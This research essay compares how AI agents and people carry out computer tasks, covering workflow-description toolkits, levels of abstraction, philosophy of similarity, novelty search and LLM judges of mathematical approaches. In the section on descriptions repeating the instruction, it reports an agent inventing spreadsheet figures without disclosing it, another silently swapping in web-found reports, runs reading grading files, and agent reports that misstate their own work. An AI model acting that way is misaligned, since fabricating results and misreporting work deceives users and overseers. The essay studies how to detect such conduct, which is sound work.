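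The hardest requirement is a common unit, since a person's log has many small actions where an agent's has a few large ones. If researchers embedded these logs unchanged, the clearest clusters would probably separate people's clicks from agents' commands. Hodoscope's summaries wouldn't solve this, because they describe one action at a time, and you can rarely tell from a single click what it was for. Researchers would first have to combine each person's clicks into stretches of work comparable to an agent's steps, and describe both in the same terms.

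## Describing workflows with a language model

Wang and colleagues had already built software that turns recorded clicks and commands into workflows. A workflow is a series of steps, each with a sub-goal, such as "clean the attendance data", and the actions that served it. The software divides a recording into steps, and a language model describes the purpose of each step in ordinary words.

Ordinary language can describe any task, because nobody has to foresee the methods workers will use. *Abstracting Cross-Domain Action Sequences into Interpretable Workflows* (2026) reports that language models given few or no examples inferred what software users were doing about as well as models trained for the purpose. The analyst can also choose any level of detail. The toolkit can split a step like "create and edit stock analysis presentations" into "set up the environment", "create the slide deck"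 and so on, down to single clicks.

People can also read the resulting workflows. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 20 regular users of AI agents to review runs that each contained an error. The users correctly judged whether the task was complete in 15 of 23 sessions with a diagram of the run's steps, compared with 7 of 23 without one. The diagram helped most when the error lay in how the steps were connected. In one task, where news articles went to the wrong destinations, correct verdicts rose from 1 in 6 to 5 in 6. The diagram helped least when the steps were right but the agent made a mistake within one of them. In that task, an agent screening job applicants accepted a fictional town as European, and correct verdicts rose from 2 in 6 to 3 in 6.

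### From a recording to a workflow

Wang and colleagues chose their 16 tasks to cover five skills shared by 287 US occupations that use computers: data analysis, engineering, routine computation, writing and design. They hired the 48 people through the freelance site Upwork and let them use any software, including AI tools. The 64 agent trajectories came from ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two configurations of the open-source coding agent OpenHands, one with GPT-4o and the other with Claude Sonnet 4.

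Even with keystrokes and scrolls merged, the average human trajectory had 29 times as many actions as the average agent trajectory, so comparing them still required a common unit.

To find a workflow, the toolkit first averages the squared pixel differences between each screenshot and the next. It marks a boundary between steps where the average is large, such as when someone switches from a browser to a code editor. This produces too many boundaries, because actions like zooming in on a page also change most of the pixels. A language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, then merges neighboring segments that belong together. For example, it would combine adjusting a column's width, making the header bold and adding borders into "apply formatting to data sheet".

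The only criterion in the published merging instructions is whether two screens show the same software. A person who alternates between a spreadsheet and a browser could therefore get more steps than an agent that does the same work in one terminal window.

The model describes the smallest segments first and then summarizes those descriptions to get the larger sub-goals. Wang and colleagues found this more accurate than starting with the largest sub-goals.

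They checked the workflows by asking the same model two yes-or-no questions about every step, and then compared its answers with people's.

| Question | Yes, human workflows | Yes, agent workflows | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the actions fit the sub-goal? | 92.8% | 95.6% | 0.637 |
| Is the step distinct from its neighbors? | 83.8% | 98.1% | 0.781 |

The first question was easy to pass because the instructions told the model to answer yes if the actions were an attempt to make progress toward the goal or if the step contained no actions.

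To compare two workflows, the model matches their steps and a person corrects the matches. The main measure is the share of steps across both workflows that have a match. Suppose a person finds the files, cleans the data, calculates totals, draws charts, makes slides and proofreads them. An agent installs some packages, processes the data, draws charts and makes slides. The person's cleaning and calculating together match the agent's "processes the data", and the charts and slides also match. Four of the person's six steps and three of the agent's four have a match, which is seven of ten steps, or 70%.

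Because one step can match several, brief descriptions can score high. If the toolkit had summarized the agent's whole run as "prepare the presentation", that one step could match all six of the person's steps, for a score of 100%.

A second measure, order preservation, is the share of matched steps that come in the same order in both workflows.

### Alike at one level, different at the next

At the top level, agents and people shared 83.0% of their steps, compared with 84.0% among people working without AI. The steps that agents and people shared came in the same order 99.8% of the time. This is not very surprising, because data has to be loaded before it can be charted.

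The 83.0% appears to be the plain average of the scores for the five skills, but the paper's more detailed breakdown gives a lower figure when it includes every agent and every person.

| Workflows compared | Shared steps |
|---|---|
| Two agents | 70.2% |
| Two people | 83.5% |
| Any agent and any person | 74.6% |
| An agent that reached the end and a person working without AI | 84.4% |

Agents resembled one another less than they resembled people, largely because some got stuck early. So the claim that agents follow human workflows holds best for agents that finished. Finishing also did not mean the work was correct. On automatic checks, people scored 84.6% on average and the four agents between 34.5% and 53.0%.

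The similarity also depended on the kind of task. It was 90.0% for engineering and 72.1% for design, where people browsed templates and moved elements around a canvas while agents wrote web pages in code. Wang and colleagues tested these scores against a chance level of 50%, and design was the only skill whose score was not significantly higher. But 50% is rather arbitrary, and matching workflows from different tasks would give a better estimate of chance.

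The top level can still show large differences. About a quarter of the human workflows involved AI tools. People who used AI for part of a task shared 76.8% of their steps with people who worked without it, but those who handed the whole task to AI shared only 40.3%, because they spent their time reviewing and debugging its output. By this measure, a person supervising an AI tool works less like other people than a capable agent does, but the 40.3% figure probably rests on about three people.

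One level down, the agents barely resemble people. Wang and colleagues compared the smaller steps within the steps that matched, separating people who used programming tools from those who did not.

| Agent | Shared with people who programmed | Shared with people who did not |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands with GPT-4o | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 | 29.6% | 5.0% |
| ChatGPT Agent | 20.0% | 3.3% |
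| Manus | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| Average | 34.9% | 7.1% |

The two results are consistent because the second comparison looks within the steps of the first. Suppose a person and an agent both make slides from a stock analysis. At the top level, they share the step "create the presentation". Within that step, the person opens PowerPoint, picks a template and drags a chart into place, while the agent installs a library, writes a script, runs it and checks that the file exists. They divide the job into the same parts but carry out this one in completely different ways. Judging whether an agent could take over one stage of a person's work requires the top-level comparison, while a person who has to work alongside the agent and take over halfway through a stage needs the lower-level one.

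Wang and colleagues found that agents wrote code in 93.8% of cases, even to design a logo, and conclude that agents are "programmatic" workers. This is a convincing description of these agents, but it is much less clear that the lower level separates agents from people, because the study includes no figure at that level for two people. If someone who scripts the analysis and someone who does it in Excel also share only 7% of their smaller steps, the 7.1% reflects a difference between workers who program and workers who don't, and the agents are among those who program. The researchers suggest that any two workers become more alike in detail when they use the same tool. The average of 34.9% also depends heavily on one agent, OpenHands on GPT-4o, without which it would be 26.5%.

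### When the description repeats the instruction

The most serious objection to these descriptions comes from the study's own recordings. The agent that could not read the scanned bills filled a spreadsheet with made-up figures, and neither its written reasoning nor the toolkit's description gave any sign of this.

Wang and colleagues report that the steps the toolkit produces often just restate the user's request. In their example, the toolkit described a step as creating a script "to extract data from 5 receipts just viewed", when the agent had invented five entries.

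This can happen because the describing model has to infer a purpose from actions and screenshots, and a script that writes five invented rows looks much like one that writes five real ones. The clearest evidence of purpose is the agent's own written account of its work, which follows the instruction. The description depends even more on that account for ChatGPT Agent and Manus, because their makers do not show the agents' actions. Wang and colleagues had to infer those actions from the reasoning the agents displayed.

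The quality check would probably have passed the step too, because the goal was a spreadsheet of bills and producing one looks like an attempt to make progress toward it.

If a person copied the figures from the bills, that step would be called something like "extract data from receipts", and the step in which the agent invented figures would match it. Fabrication could therefore raise an agent's similarity to people. Another agent had trouble extracting numbers from the company reports a user had supplied, so it searched the web for reports and used those instead. The label "gather figures from company reports" would fit both what it was asked to do and what it did.

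The descriptions of human workflows were good enough to be useful. When Wang and colleagues gave an agent the workflow of a person who had done the bills task, the agent went through the bills one at a time, as the person had, and completed the task correctly. The problem is mainly with describing workers whose actual behavior differs from their stated purpose.

### Describing first, then checking

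Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could train agents to disclose such behavior, or that the toolkit could look for gaps between the instruction and the agent's actions. The second remedy requires a description of the agent's actions that is not based on the instruction.

Other researchers already write instructions of this kind. *AgentHER* (2026), which turns failed runs into training data, asks a model for a factual summary of what the agent achieved "regardless of the original goal" and tells it not to infer anything. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) tells its summarizer to describe visible actions and edits without guessing at correctness or unseen reasoning. But that summarizer also receives the task description and a reference solution, so it could still repeat them.

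It would be safer to withhold the instruction until the description is finished. *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can infer the task without it. The model compares the screenshots before and after each action, describes what changed, and groups these changes into larger activities and tasks. On 38 of the human recordings from the 2025 study, two language-model judges rated the inferred task as matching the real one in 94.7% and 89.5% of cases. For coding agents on other tasks, the figures were 93.2% and 98.7%, but the researchers tested only successful runs there, and the hard case is an unsuccessful run that looks like a successful one.

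The description then has to be checked against the request. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), people did this by hand for computer-use agents, judging which sub-goal each step aimed at and whether the step advanced or completed it. The agents completed 65.3% of the sub-goals and never attempted 23.1%. *MCAIR* (2026) applies a similar test to an agent's final report. It counts a report as unfaithful if it leads the user to believe the task is complete when the trajectory does not support this, whether or not the agent meant to deceive.

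An agent's own report cannot replace the description. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* found that such reports mention about one action in eleven and drift back toward the original plan, more so when the agent has departed further from it.

Even a strictly factual description might not have exposed the invented figures, because reading the bills and guessing the figures can produce the same recorded actions. Someone still has to compare the figures with the bills. The reviewers in Wu and colleagues' study had the same problem with the fictional town.

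### One model as writer, grader and matcher

Comparing separately written descriptions also requires matching their steps, which MAP's fixed labels make unnecessary. Matching involves choosing a level of abstraction, because only a lenient matcher will treat "prepare the data" and "remove duplicate rows" as the same step.

In the 2025 study, Claude Sonnet 3.7 merged the segments, wrote the sub-goals, graded them and proposed the matches. If it tended to accept an agent's account when writing a description, it would probably accept the same account when grading. People corrected the matches and checked the grades, which helps, but they used the same lenient grading criterion.

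Jiang and colleagues, two of whom worked on the original study, later gave the toolkit a harder test. They ran it on the 38 recordings with a newer model, GPT-5.4, and asked two other models whether each description faithfully summarized what had happened. GPT-5.5 accepted 30.3% of the descriptions and Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 68.6%. Both figures are far below the original 92.8%, although the question was different. Jiang and colleagues were also promoting a rival method, which scored 74.9% and 87.8% respectively.

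The two judges' scores for the same descriptions of the same recordings differed by 38 percentage points, which is almost as troubling as the low scores. Both judges still rated the new method higher, so a model's grades may be more useful for ranking methods than for measuring their accuracy.

The toolkit has difficulty partly because it writes a workflow as a list, while people often repeat steps in real work. Jiang and colleagues found people correcting errors in 89% of the sessions, searching around in 87% and switching between tasks in 61%. Their method can record a repeated step as a loop that runs once for each item ("set up an account for each user") or until some condition holds ("change the page and test it until the test passes"). In a plain list, someone who needed five attempts at a formula may get five steps, while someone who got it right the first time gets one. The four extra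 steps may lack a match, which lowers the similarity between the two workflows even if both people used the same formula. The model may instead merge all five attempts into one step, so the list no longer shows the failed attempts.

The number of steps also depends on the settings. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, used the toolkit to estimate how much of their work 40 programmers handed over to AI. They lowered the threshold for a change of screen to avoid losing any activity, then filtered out the resulting steps that had descriptions like "No meaningful action visible". The remaining workflows averaged 150 steps for programmers who had one hour and 176 for those who had four.

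Their score is the share of steps that a programmer saved by using AI. If a workflow has 10 steps and the same work without AI would take an estimated 16, the score is 6/16, or 37.5%. The score makes sense only if steps are about the same size, as Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge. The share of matching steps depends on the same assumption, because a step that covers an hour's work counts the same as one that covers a minute's.

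### Later comparisons

The agents in the study date from 2025, and agents have improved a lot since. The finding that they had trouble with scanned bills is probably the most outdated. The speed and cost figures are also out of date. On tasks that agents and people both completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time, and a run of OpenHands cost $0.94 or $2.39, depending on the model, compared with $24.79 for a person.

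Two comparisons from 2026 suggest that agents other than those four also resemble humans at a high level of abstraction and differ from them at a low level. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues found much the same pattern with Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it used a mouse and keyboard, though the pattern was less clear when it had only a keyboard.

The other comparison, *TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), covers machine-learning competitions on Kaggle, where people and agents revise a program many times to improve its score. The researchers compared 430 human trajectories from seven competitions with 207 from two agent systems, Codex and MLEvolve, both using the small model GPT-5.4-mini. They labeled each revision from fixed lists instead of describing it freely. With broad labels, Codex's mix of revisions was about as close to that of top competitors as groups of people were to one another, while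 MLEvolve's was further away. With detailed labels, both systems differed clearly from people. For example, the systems swapped one pretrained model for another less than a tenth as often.

The broad labels conceal differences in how people and agents use ensembling, which means combining the predictions of several models. People and both agent systems all did it. The top competitors mostly added new models to the combination, while 78% of Codex's ensembling revisions only changed the weights of models already in it. Adding or replacing a model made a person's next version 6.4 percentage points more likely to improve, and reweighting made it 5.8 points less likely. Neither kind of change made any difference for Codex.

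## Choosing the level by purpose, or using several levels

We cannot tell from the Kaggle programs whether adding a model to an ensemble and reweighting its existing models are one kind of revision or two. According to an old argument in philosophy, questions like this have no answer until someone says what the comparison is for.

### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman (1972), in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, argued that calling two things similar tells us very little until we know in what respect. In one of his examples, someone who keeps hitting a tennis ball against a barn door is repeating one behavior, though the movements vary widely. In another, a person who has just swatted a fly and hears "Do that again" could reasonably ask whether to swat another fly or make the same movement. Two musical performances are of the same symphony if both follow its score,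 however different they sound. Ordinary actions have no score, and Goodman thought that how we classify them varies with our purposes and interests.

Once someone names the respect in which two things are similar, the word "similar" adds nothing. "The two workers are similar in that both saved the file with a script" means only that both saved the file with a script. Researchers can apply this by listing the steps that agents and people shared, because a reader can't know which steps those were from "Agents and people shared 83% of their steps" alone.

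Goodman argued that any two things share exactly as many properties as any other two, so counting shared properties cannot show how similar two things are.

### The ugly duckling theorem

Satosi Watanabe had proved a version of this claim. He called it the theorem of the ugly duckling because it seems to imply that an ugly duckling and a swan are as much alike as two swans. Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* sets out the theorem in detail.

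A tiny case is enough to see why it holds. Describe each trajectory by two yes-or-no features, whether the worker wrote a script or used the menus, and whether the worker checked the result. There are four possible kinds of trajectory:

- A: script, checked
- B: script, not checked
- C: menus, checked
- D: menus, not checked

A predicate is anything that can be true or false of a trajectory. It is either true or false of each of the four kinds, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 predicates, including one that is true of everything and one that is true of nothing. A predicate that A and B share must be true of both, but it can be true or false of C and of D, so A and B share 2 × 2 = 4 predicates. Every other pair also shares four, including A and D, which differ in both features.

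| Shared by A and B | Shared by A and D |
|---|---|
| Wrote a script | Either wrote a script and checked, or did neither |
| Wrote a script or checked | Wrote a script or did not check |
| Wrote a script or did not check | Used the menus or checked |
| True of every kind | True of every kind |

Each kind satisfies eight predicates. Any two kinds share four, and each has four that the other lacks, so the shared proportion is always four of the twelve predicates that at least one of them satisfies, or one third.

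It is hard to find a rule that removes only artificial predicates, such as the first entry on the right, which most people will say is not a real property. The philosopher David Armstrong proposed admitting properties joined by "and" but not properties joined by "or". Blumson explains that this rule, applied consistently, leaves nothing with more than one property. If a trajectory has the properties "script" and "checked", it also has the property "script and checked". But "script" is logically equivalent to "script, or script and checked", which joins two properties with "or", so the rule excludes "script".

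Blumson's solution is to keep all the predicates and give them different weights. If the choice of tool has a weight of 3, checking has a weight of 1 and everything else has a weight of 0, then A and B share a weight of 3 out of a total of 5, or 60%, while A and C share 1 out of 7, or 14%. Swapping the two weights makes A 60% similar to C and 14% similar to B.

An encoding is an extreme weighting that gives full weight to the distinctions it keeps and none to the others. The theorem shows that comparing trajectories requires some weighting, but it doesn't settle whether some weightings are better than others. Goodman thought weights reflect what matters to the person comparing, while David Lewis thought some properties are objectively more natural than others. Blumson's solution is compatible with either view.

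### When two algorithms are the same

Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no single definition of sameness is possible even for computer programs, which spell out every step.

One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. Euclid repeatedly subtracted the smaller number from the larger. Starting from 48 and 18, this gives 30 and 18, then 12 and 18, then 12 and 6, then 6 and 6, so the answer is 6. The modern version divides and keeps the remainder. Dividing 48 by 18 leaves 12, 18 by 12 leaves 6, and 12 by 6 leaves 0, so the answer is again 6. The subtraction version is slower, but a child who has not learned division can use it. Mathematicians still call both versions the Euclidean algorithm. On a very simple machine that writes numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is to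 subtract repeatedly, and the two versions can become the same program. So a lower-level description can hide a distinction that is visible at a higher level.

Whether two algorithms count as the same also depends on what they are for. A program can store a long intermediate result, or save memory by recomputing each character of it when needed. Someone programming a device with little memory would call these different algorithms, while someone whose device has plenty might see only an implementation detail. People's interests matter too. Blass and colleagues remark that an algorithm's inventor is more likely to call a later variation "the same" than the person who came up with the variation.

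Their most troublesome example for anyone who uses encodings comes from sorting exam papers. Blass splits the stack into small piles, sorts each pile by inserting papers one at a time, and merges the piles in pairs. This is standard insertion sort when there is only one pile, and standard mergesort when each pile holds one paper. Changing the pile size slightly at each step gives a chain of versions between them. A reasonable person could call each version the same algorithm as the next without accepting that insertion sort and mergesort are the same.

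If one trajectory has the same label as a second, and the second has the same label as a third, then the first and third also share that label. So when trajectories form a chain in which each is almost identical to the next, any encoding must either give the whole chain one label or give different labels to two trajectories that are almost identical.

*A metric on programs computing the same function* (Doubrovinski, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no question with a distance. One program can be turned into another by a chain of rewriting rules, each of which must leave every program's results unchanged. The distance is the complexity of the most complex rule in the simplest such chain. Adding a comment takes a simple rule, while replacing one algorithm with a very different one may take a complicated rule. For any function defined on infinitely many inputs, no procedure can calculate or approximate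 this distance, even with a perfect list of which programs eventually stop. The measure also goes against intuition about the exam papers. Only the hardest step in a chain counts, so insertion sort and mergesort can be no further apart than the most distant pair of neighboring programs in any chain connecting them.

### Divisions that support prediction

Even so, some groupings are better than others, and Goodman's example of three glasses suggests why. The first contains water, the second hydrochloric acid and the third water with a drop of red dye. The first two look alike, but a thirsty person needs to group the first with the third. Goodman used the example to show that circumstances change which things are similar. But a liquid's composition also predicts far more than its color does, including its effects on metal, skin and anyone who drinks it. Philosophers call groups whose members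 share many further properties natural kinds. A photographer who needs two clear glasses can still sort by color, but that grouping is useful for little else.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) applies a similar test to descriptions of behavior. He counts a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than listing every item and still supports prediction. A log in which someone copies and pastes 200 times, with three slips, contains about 400 actions. "Copy and paste, 200 times, with slips at these three points" is much shorter and still gives a good idea of what the worker will do next. Dennett's main concern is beliefs and desires. If we know that a worker wants to keep a report, we can predict that a copy will end up on the disk, whichever keys the worker presses. A goal label can therefore be informative even though it leaves out nearly everything in the log.

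This is a good answer to the claim that all similarities are equal, but it doesn't identify one correct level. Dennett accepts that two observers could trade brevity against accuracy differently and find two equally real patterns in the same behavior. The patterns they can find also depend on what was recorded. If the record contains only the sorted exam papers, insertion sort and mergesort predict it equally well, and telling them apart requires a record of the steps or the time taken.

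Someone also has to decide what to predict, after which the data can settle much of the rest. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* notes that, given a whole collection of signals from one source, there is a technique for building the smallest model with all the predictive power the signals allow. Goodman was therefore right that the purpose comes first, but a researcher who has stated a purpose can still choose a bad encoding for it. Drawing on research in psychology, Decock and Douven (2011) conclude in *Similarity After Goodman* that his critique offers valuable insights but no reason to give up on similarity.

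### Robots rewarded for novelty

Engineers met the same problem when they tried to make novelty drive a search. An evolutionary algorithm makes random changes to a set of robot controllers, keeps the ones that score best, and repeats. If the score is how close the robot gets to the exit of a maze, the search can get stuck in a dead end next to the exit. Lehman and Stanley proposed ignoring the exit and rewarding robots for behaving differently from earlier ones. In this method, novelty search, a robot's score is its average distance from the $K$ most similar behaviors seen so far:

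$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

where $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th closest behavior to that of robot $x$.

The designer has to choose which numbers describe a behavior. Lehman and Stanley used each robot's final position, so two robots that reached the same corner by different routes counted as the same. If they had recorded the whole path, the second robot would have counted as novel. *Agent Spaces* (2021) concludes that the variety the search achieves, and even its final result, depend on the practitioner's beliefs.

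Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, compared two ways of describing a robot's run through a maze, by its final position or by eight positions recorded along its path. They tested both in three mazes, with 70 runs for each version. The final position worked better in one maze, made no significant difference in another, and was substantially worse in the third. They had expected the final position to help in the third maze, and suspect that its many narrow corridors made a robot's route matter as well as its end point.

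In a simpler experiment with a clearer result, the search had to move a point from one corner of a 100-by-100 grid to the opposite corner. Each candidate also had three points irrelevant to the task. When the description included all four points, 29 of the 70 runs failed within two million attempts. When it included only the relevant point, the search took 63,440 attempts on average.

Kistemaker and Whiteson then halved the number of descriptions by folding the grid, so that squares that landed on each other counted as the same. Folding along the diagonal from start to goal merged squares with equally good prospects, and the average fell to 27,427 attempts. Folding along the other diagonal merged just as many squares, but only 6 of the 70 runs succeeded, because that fold put the start on the goal and reaching the goal no longer counted as new.

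The two folds keep the same amount of detail, yet one more than doubled the speed of the search and the other nearly ruined it. So it matters which differences are removed, as well as how much detail is kept. The researchers advise merging behaviors with the same prospects, but warn that identifying such behaviors may be as hard as solving the task.

Irrelevant detail also causes problems in work on groups of robots. In *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013), adding features such as average movement lowered performance, because the search could keep finding new patterns of movement in which no robot survived. Engineers can tell that a description is bad when the robots fail to get out of the maze. Researchers comparing agents with people have no such test for a novelty rate, so they need better reasons for choosing an encoding.

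### Rules for choosing a level

One rule is to keep the distinctions that predict the outcome, and merge two labels if the chance of success is the same under both. If workers who check their results succeed 90% of the time and the others 60%, whichever tool they use, the rule keeps the distinction between checking and not checking and merges the labels for different tools. This suits someone who wants to predict or improve an agent's success. The learned encoding of Gill and colleagues automates the rule, and both are weak at finding new approaches. The rule can also give different answers for people and agents, as with the two kinds of ensembling revision. A researcher would then have to say whose success the encoding should predict.

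A safety researcher might instead keep the details that affect harm. If scripts overwrite someone else's file in 2% of runs and menus never do, the researcher would record which tool was used and could leave out checking, the reverse of the previous result. The researcher would also distinguish the runs that Bühler and colleagues found reading the files used for grading from other runs that passed the same tests. But serious harms are often rare. With a 2% risk per run, there is a 36% chance that 50 scripted runs will include no overwritten file. The researcher therefore has to judge which harms are possible instead of relying on those observed, and will miss any that nobody thought of.

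Neither rule determines how much detail a sample can support. A researcher can decide that by choosing the most detailed level at which held-out people are rarely novel. If "rarely" means at most one person in ten, exact logs fail for the ten people with the spreadsheet, because every person is new at that level. Labels that combine the tool with the method pass, because only the script writer is new. Under those labels, the agent's novelty rate averages 19% when each person is left out in turn, compared with 10% for people. The difference comes from the one run that invented its total, so the rule works well here.

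The rule is fragile, however, because the result still depends on having one script writer in the sample. The chosen level also depends on the budget, because recruiting more people makes each person's label more likely to be shared, so more detailed levels pass. The rule also doesn't account for whether a detail matters. It would keep a label for whether the worker's screen was in dark mode if enough people used each setting.

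Fixing the level before seeing the data prevents the worst abuse, choosing labels because they make an agent look original or ordinary. This is compatible with the held-out rule if the researchers choose the level from people's trajectories and only then look at the agent's. The chosen level can still be a poor one, as Kistemaker and Whiteson's third maze shows. Fixing it early can also hide unexpected behavior. Researchers who had settled on "menus", "formulas" and "script" would have labeled the invented total "script". They should be free to report such a discovery, as long as they say they added the label afterwards.

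The remaining rule is to report the result of the comparison at every level, which MAP makes possible for work at a screen. Readers then don't have to rely on an author's choice of level, and they can see at which levels the agent differs from people. Finding that an agent differs only in its keystrokes is very different from finding that it pursues other goals.

### Whether several levels avoid a verdict

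A developer who asks whether an agent's solution is new may want a single answer rather than "yes, yes, yes, no". When each level merges labels from the one below, the series reduces to the highest level at which the trajectory is still new. That level is the method for the agent that saved its report with a script, and the approach for Liam Price's solution to the Erdős problem. Naming the level gives the developer a definite answer that is more informative than "new".

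The shortcut fails when neither level's categories can be formed by merging the other's, as with the tool and method labels for the spreadsheet. An agent can then use a new method without using a new tool, and the report should include both facts.

The complaint is more serious when several levels give an author more results to choose from. MAP's five sets of labels and three similarity measures give 15 comparisons for each pair of groups. If each had a 5% chance of showing a difference by luck and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 54%. MAP's comparisons overlap, so the true figure is probably lower, but an author could still pick the most striking result.

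Researchers can limit this by naming in advance the level that will decide their question and reporting the others alongside it. The decision they need to make usually suggests which level to choose. In the study of office work, for example, handing over a whole stage required a different level from taking over halfway through one.

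## Whether people and models agree that two solutions share an approach

Comparing trajectories at any level above recorded actions requires a person or, often, a language model to decide which pieces of work match at that level. Researchers have tested such decisions most thoroughly in mathematics, where solutions are short, answers are easy to check and many methods have names.

### Eighty pairs of solutions

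Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, studied correct solutions to the same problem. They count two solutions as different approaches if they diverge meaningfully in at least one of three respects:

- the mathematical tools, such as algebra or geometry
- the structural definitions, meaning how the solver sets up the problem, for example with an auxiliary function or by direct substitution
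- the representational viewpoint, such as geometry with or without coordinates

The researchers recruited 17 graduate students and gave them 80 pairs of solutions written by language models, four pairs for each of 20 competition-style problems. Two students independently labelled each pair "same approach" or "different approach". The two labels matched for 64 pairs, or 80%.

Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, so 80% agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.6. Agreement varied by subject. It was 91% in intermediate algebra but 67% in geometry and in counting and probability, where kappa was about 0.34. The pairs were probably easier to classify than average, because Lee and colleagues kept a problem only if they could find two pairs of solutions that clearly shared an approach and two that did not. This would tend to exclude solutions they found hard to classify.

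The researchers settled the 16 disputed pairs themselves and then tested GPT-5.2 as a judge. It matched the final labels on 68 of the 80 pairs, or 85%, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points because the sample was small. The two students matched the final labels 90% of the time on average, since one of them must have matched on each disputed pair. The judge therefore did a little worse than a typical student, although the students had an advantage because their own labels helped set the answers. The 80% agreement between the students isn't comparable with the judge's 85%, because it measures how often they matched each other.

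GPT-5.2, the judge, was very reliable where people agreed, matching 62 of the 64 undisputed pairs. It matched 6 of the 16 disputed pairs, where random guessing would have averaged 8, but those pairs may have no right answer. Claude Sonnet 5 also scored 85% overall, with 57 undisputed pairs and 11 disputed ones, so the two models must have given different answers on at least 10 of the 80 pairs.

### Why word overlap and embeddings fail

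Measuring the distance between two texts takes fewer resources than asking a judge. Lee and colleagues tried two common measures, the share of word pairs two solutions have in common and the distance between their embeddings. Both sometimes put solutions with the same approach farther apart than solutions with different approaches.

One cause is that most solutions to a problem restate the same conditions, take the same first steps and present the answer in the same way. For the median problem in the study, the average word in a correct solution appeared in 61.2% of correct solutions. Both measures were much worse at distinguishing approaches on problems with more overlap than that.

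The other cause is paraphrase. A solver can write the same line as "y = mx + b" or "mx − y + b = 0". If each symbol counts as a word, the first version has four word pairs and the second has six. They share only "+ b", one of nine distinct pairs, so the distance between them is 8/9, or 0.89. When Lee and colleagues rewrote solutions with small changes like this one, solutions with the same approach ended up farther apart than unaltered solutions with different approaches.

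The researchers then tested five measures of variety on harder comparisons. Each comparison used two sets of four solutions to the same problem, with one set covering one more approach than the other. They checked whether each measure scored the set with more approaches higher, which guessing would get right half the time. The measures did well at telling one approach from two, but much worse with two against three or three against four, when both sets already contained varied text. This was also true of two measures designed for mathematics, one that counts distinct equations and one that has a language model break solutions into steps before comparing embeddings.

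GPT-5.2 supplied the approach labels for these comparisons, so the test only shows how far the measures differ from GPT-5.2's judgments. The results with human labels support the same conclusion, though. They are a reason for caution when clustering trajectories by embedding, because distance can show that a set of trajectories is varied without showing how many approaches it contains.

### One triangle under three sets of instructions

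The students saw only the three ways in which approaches can differ. GPT-5.2 had further instructions, because judges in early trials had separated solutions over notation, formatting or an extra check of the answer. Lee and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to merge solutions whenever the distinction was doubtful, and usually to merge two solutions if the same one-sentence explanation of why the method works would fit both.

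Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, set a much lower threshold for calling two solutions different. To train models to give more varied answers, they had another model, Llama-3.3-70B, label pairs of mathematical solutions. Their instructions count two solutions as different even if they share a general approach, as long as they differ meaningfully in intermediate steps crucial to the solution. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, had a similar aim but told their judge to separate solutions only when the overarching strategies are "completely distinct", and to ignore differences in sub-steps.

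A problem from Lee and colleagues' paper shows how much this matters. A triangle has sides AB = 9, BC = 12 and AC = 15. The bisector of angle C meets AB at D. How long is CD?

The paper shows six solutions by one model, all with the right answer, 4√10. All six begin with the angle bisector theorem, which says that CD divides AB in the ratio of the neighboring sides, 15 to 12, so AD = 5 and DB = 4. Four of the solutions then use a formula for the length of the bisector, one uses Stewart's theorem, and one uses the law of cosines. The last row of the table adds a solution that doesn't locate D. Since 9² + 12² = 15², the angle at B is a right angle, so CD can be found from BC and half the angle at C.

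| Solution | How it finds CD |
|---|---|
| Bisector formula | CD² = 15 × 12 × (1 − 9²/27²) = 160 |
| Stewart's theorem | 9 × (CD² + 5 × 4) = 15² × 4 + 12² × 5, so CD² = 160 |
| Law of cosines | CD² = 15² + 5² − 2 × 15 × 5 × 3/5 = 160 |
| Half angle | CD = 12 ÷ (3/√10) = 4√10 |

An analyst following Li and colleagues would probably count four approaches, because the choice of theorem is a crucial step. Under the rule in *Rewarding the Rare*, there are probably two. The solutions using the bisector formula, Stewart's theorem and the law of cosines share a plan, which is to locate D and then calculate the length, while the half-angle solution follows a different one.

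Lee and colleagues' instructions could support a count of either four or two. Treating named theorems as different tools favors four. But every solution except the half-angle one fits the description "divide AB in the right ratio, then get CD from the known lengths", and this favors two. A mathematician could also defend merging because the bisector formula follows from Stewart's theorem, which follows from the law of cosines.

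Suppose the only human solution in the reference set uses the bisector formula, and an agent produces the other three. The agent's novelty rate is 100% if the four solutions count as four approaches and 33% if they count as two.

Researchers differ on whether factoring a quadratic equation and using the quadratic formula are different approaches. Hu and colleagues use the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0 to explain what they mean by a strategy. They write that two solutions that apply the quadratic formula with more or less working shown are the same, but that factoring the equation into (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0 is "a genuinely different solution path". Lee and colleagues would count factoring and the formula as one approach when selecting problems for their study, because they told GPT-5.2 to record a single approach whenever a problem amounts to solving one standard equation, and gave quadratics as an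 example.

The level of abstraction can also shift within a study. The judge in Hu and colleagues' *Rewarding the Rare* must state its own criteria before grouping each set of solutions, so it may use different levels for different problems. The paper reports no comparison between the judge's groups and groups made by people.

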